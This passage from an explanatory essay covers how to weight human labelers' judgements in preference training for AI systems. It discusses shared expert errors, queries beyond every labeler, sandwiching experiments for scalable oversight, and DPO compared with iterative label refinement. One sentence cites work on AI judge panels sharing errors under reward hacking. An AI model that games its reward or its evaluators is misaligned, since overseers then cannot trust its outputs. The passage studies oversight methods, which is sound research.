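There seems to be no published data on how labelers' scores on skill questions vary with schooling, language or nationality. The nearest example is *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), which recruited 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States to compare AI-generated images. It excluded workers who weren't native English speakers, didn't follow the instructions or had a poor understanding of probability. This left 29 workers, but that total doesn't show how many each rule removed. The probability check made differences between the images clearer.

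Other projects select labelers directly by background. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) mostly limited recruitment to people with at least a technical or community college degree. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of argument-quality datasets, found that researchers rarely recorded labelers' political views. Without such records, nobody can check whether weighting has shifted the political balance of the feedback.

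Developers who do keep them can calculate each group's share of the total weight before and after weighting. On questions of preference, they could then set the weights so that each group's share matches its share of the people who will use the system.

Diversity among labelers can matter for factual questions too. Coyne points out that people are often best placed to see how a decision could harm them. A patient who lives hours from a clinic may notice that "see your doctor first" isn't enough advice for someone who has already taken both drugs, and a pharmacology quiz wouldn't give her credit for noticing that.

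### Errors that experts share

Experts can share misconceptions. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, and anyone who blamed bacteria on a medical quiz in 1980 would have lost points. Skill questions can't expose this kind of error because the people who write the answer key learned from the same textbooks as the experts. Weighting labelers by their scores then gives the error more influence.

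Adding experts doesn't help much either when they share the same errors. Suppose pharmacists are right on 80% of hard queries. If their errors were independent, an answer that five of them all chose would be correct 99.9% of the time. But suppose they are all wrong on the same 10% of hard queries because they learned from the same misleading textbooks, and their remaining errors are independent. Each pharmacist is still right 80% of the time, but an answer that all five choose is correct only 83% of the time.

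Panels of AI judges can also share errors, according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) and *JABER* (2026). To catch a shared error, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the same training. For a question about taking two drugs together, that could be the medical records of patients who took both. If the developer instead hires more experts to check the first group, the new experts must be assessed too, a problem that *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) raises.

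### Queries beyond every labeler

Some queries may be too hard for every available labeler. Under the reliability formula, the pharmacist is right 51.3% of the time on a query with a difficulty of 5, and a lay user is right 50.1% of the time. Both vote weights are then close to zero, although the pharmacist's is still many times the lay user's. Even a majority vote of 100 such pharmacists with independent errors would be right only about 60% of the time.

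The developer therefore has to keep the absolute size of the weights, not only their ratio. Rescaling them so that every query has the same total influence on training would make the pharmacist's near-guess count as much as a confident judgement on an easy query.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes a way to prepare for tasks whose results no expert can check. In a sandwiching experiment, researchers choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts, who only assess the result at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. A method that works reliably in such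 experiments might also work when no expert can check the result.

In a first experiment, people with a chatbot's help scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone on two question-answering tests with known answers, and up to 36 points higher than they had without help. The GPQA results for OpenAI's o1 suggest that some queries are already too hard for the available experts, at least in exams.

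### When preference training adds little

Unreliable comparisons may also call for a different training method. Ye and colleagues first trained a model to imitate unreliable example answers, called demonstrations. When they then used DPO to train it on unreliable comparisons, the model barely improved and sometimes got worse. DPO needed a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model to avoid learning the labelers' mistakes, but this penalty also kept the model from correcting the errors it had learned from the demonstrations.

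In a test on grade-school mathematics, DPO became useful again when the comparisons were always correct. A half-and-half mixture of correct and unreliable comparisons also helped when the penalty was suitable. These results support getting better comparisons, for instance by sending questions about drugs to pharmacists. Reweighting might have a similar effect if it makes the comparisons more reliable overall, since the developer could then use a weaker penalty, but Ye and colleagues didn't test that.

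They proposed iterative label refinement instead, which uses comparisons to correct the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations in half and train one model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts it didn't train on.
3. Ask a labeler to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration, and replace the demonstration if the new answer wins. In the simulated experiments, at most 15% of demonstrations could change in each round.
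4. Train a fresh model on the updated demonstrations, then repeat.

This method did better than DPO in four simulated settings, which covered mathematics, database code and following instructions safely, and with real people working under time limits. But the human results most resembled simulations with poor demonstrations and reliable comparisons, probably because the instructions were easy to judge even in a hurry. The human results therefore don't really test unreliable comparisons.

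Ye and colleagues say that refinement improves the demonstrations as long as labelers choose the better answer more than half the time. The threshold also depends on how often the new answers are better. Suppose that for 100 drug prompts exactly one of the two answers is correct, and in 60 cases it is the new one.

| Labeler's reliability | Wrong demonstrations corrected | Correct demonstrations lost | Net change |
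|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57 | 2 | +55 |
| 54% | 32 | 18 | +14 |
| 30% | 18 | 28 | −10 |

Here labelers need to be right more than 40% of the time. If the new answer were correct in only 40 cases, labelers would need to be right more than 60% of the time. Lay users who are right 30% of the time, as on the simvastatin query, would make the demonstrations worse either way. The limit on replacements doesn't prevent this, because the method keeps the replacements that labelers are most confident about, whether or not the labelers are right.

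Even with refinement, developers therefore still need to find out who knows pharmacology. A developer with only a few pharmacists might still get more from asking them to check demonstrations about drugs than from giving their comparisons more weight. However, Ye and colleagues tested only DPO, so their results don't show whether training with a separate reward model would fail in the same way, or whether expert weights would prevent that failure.
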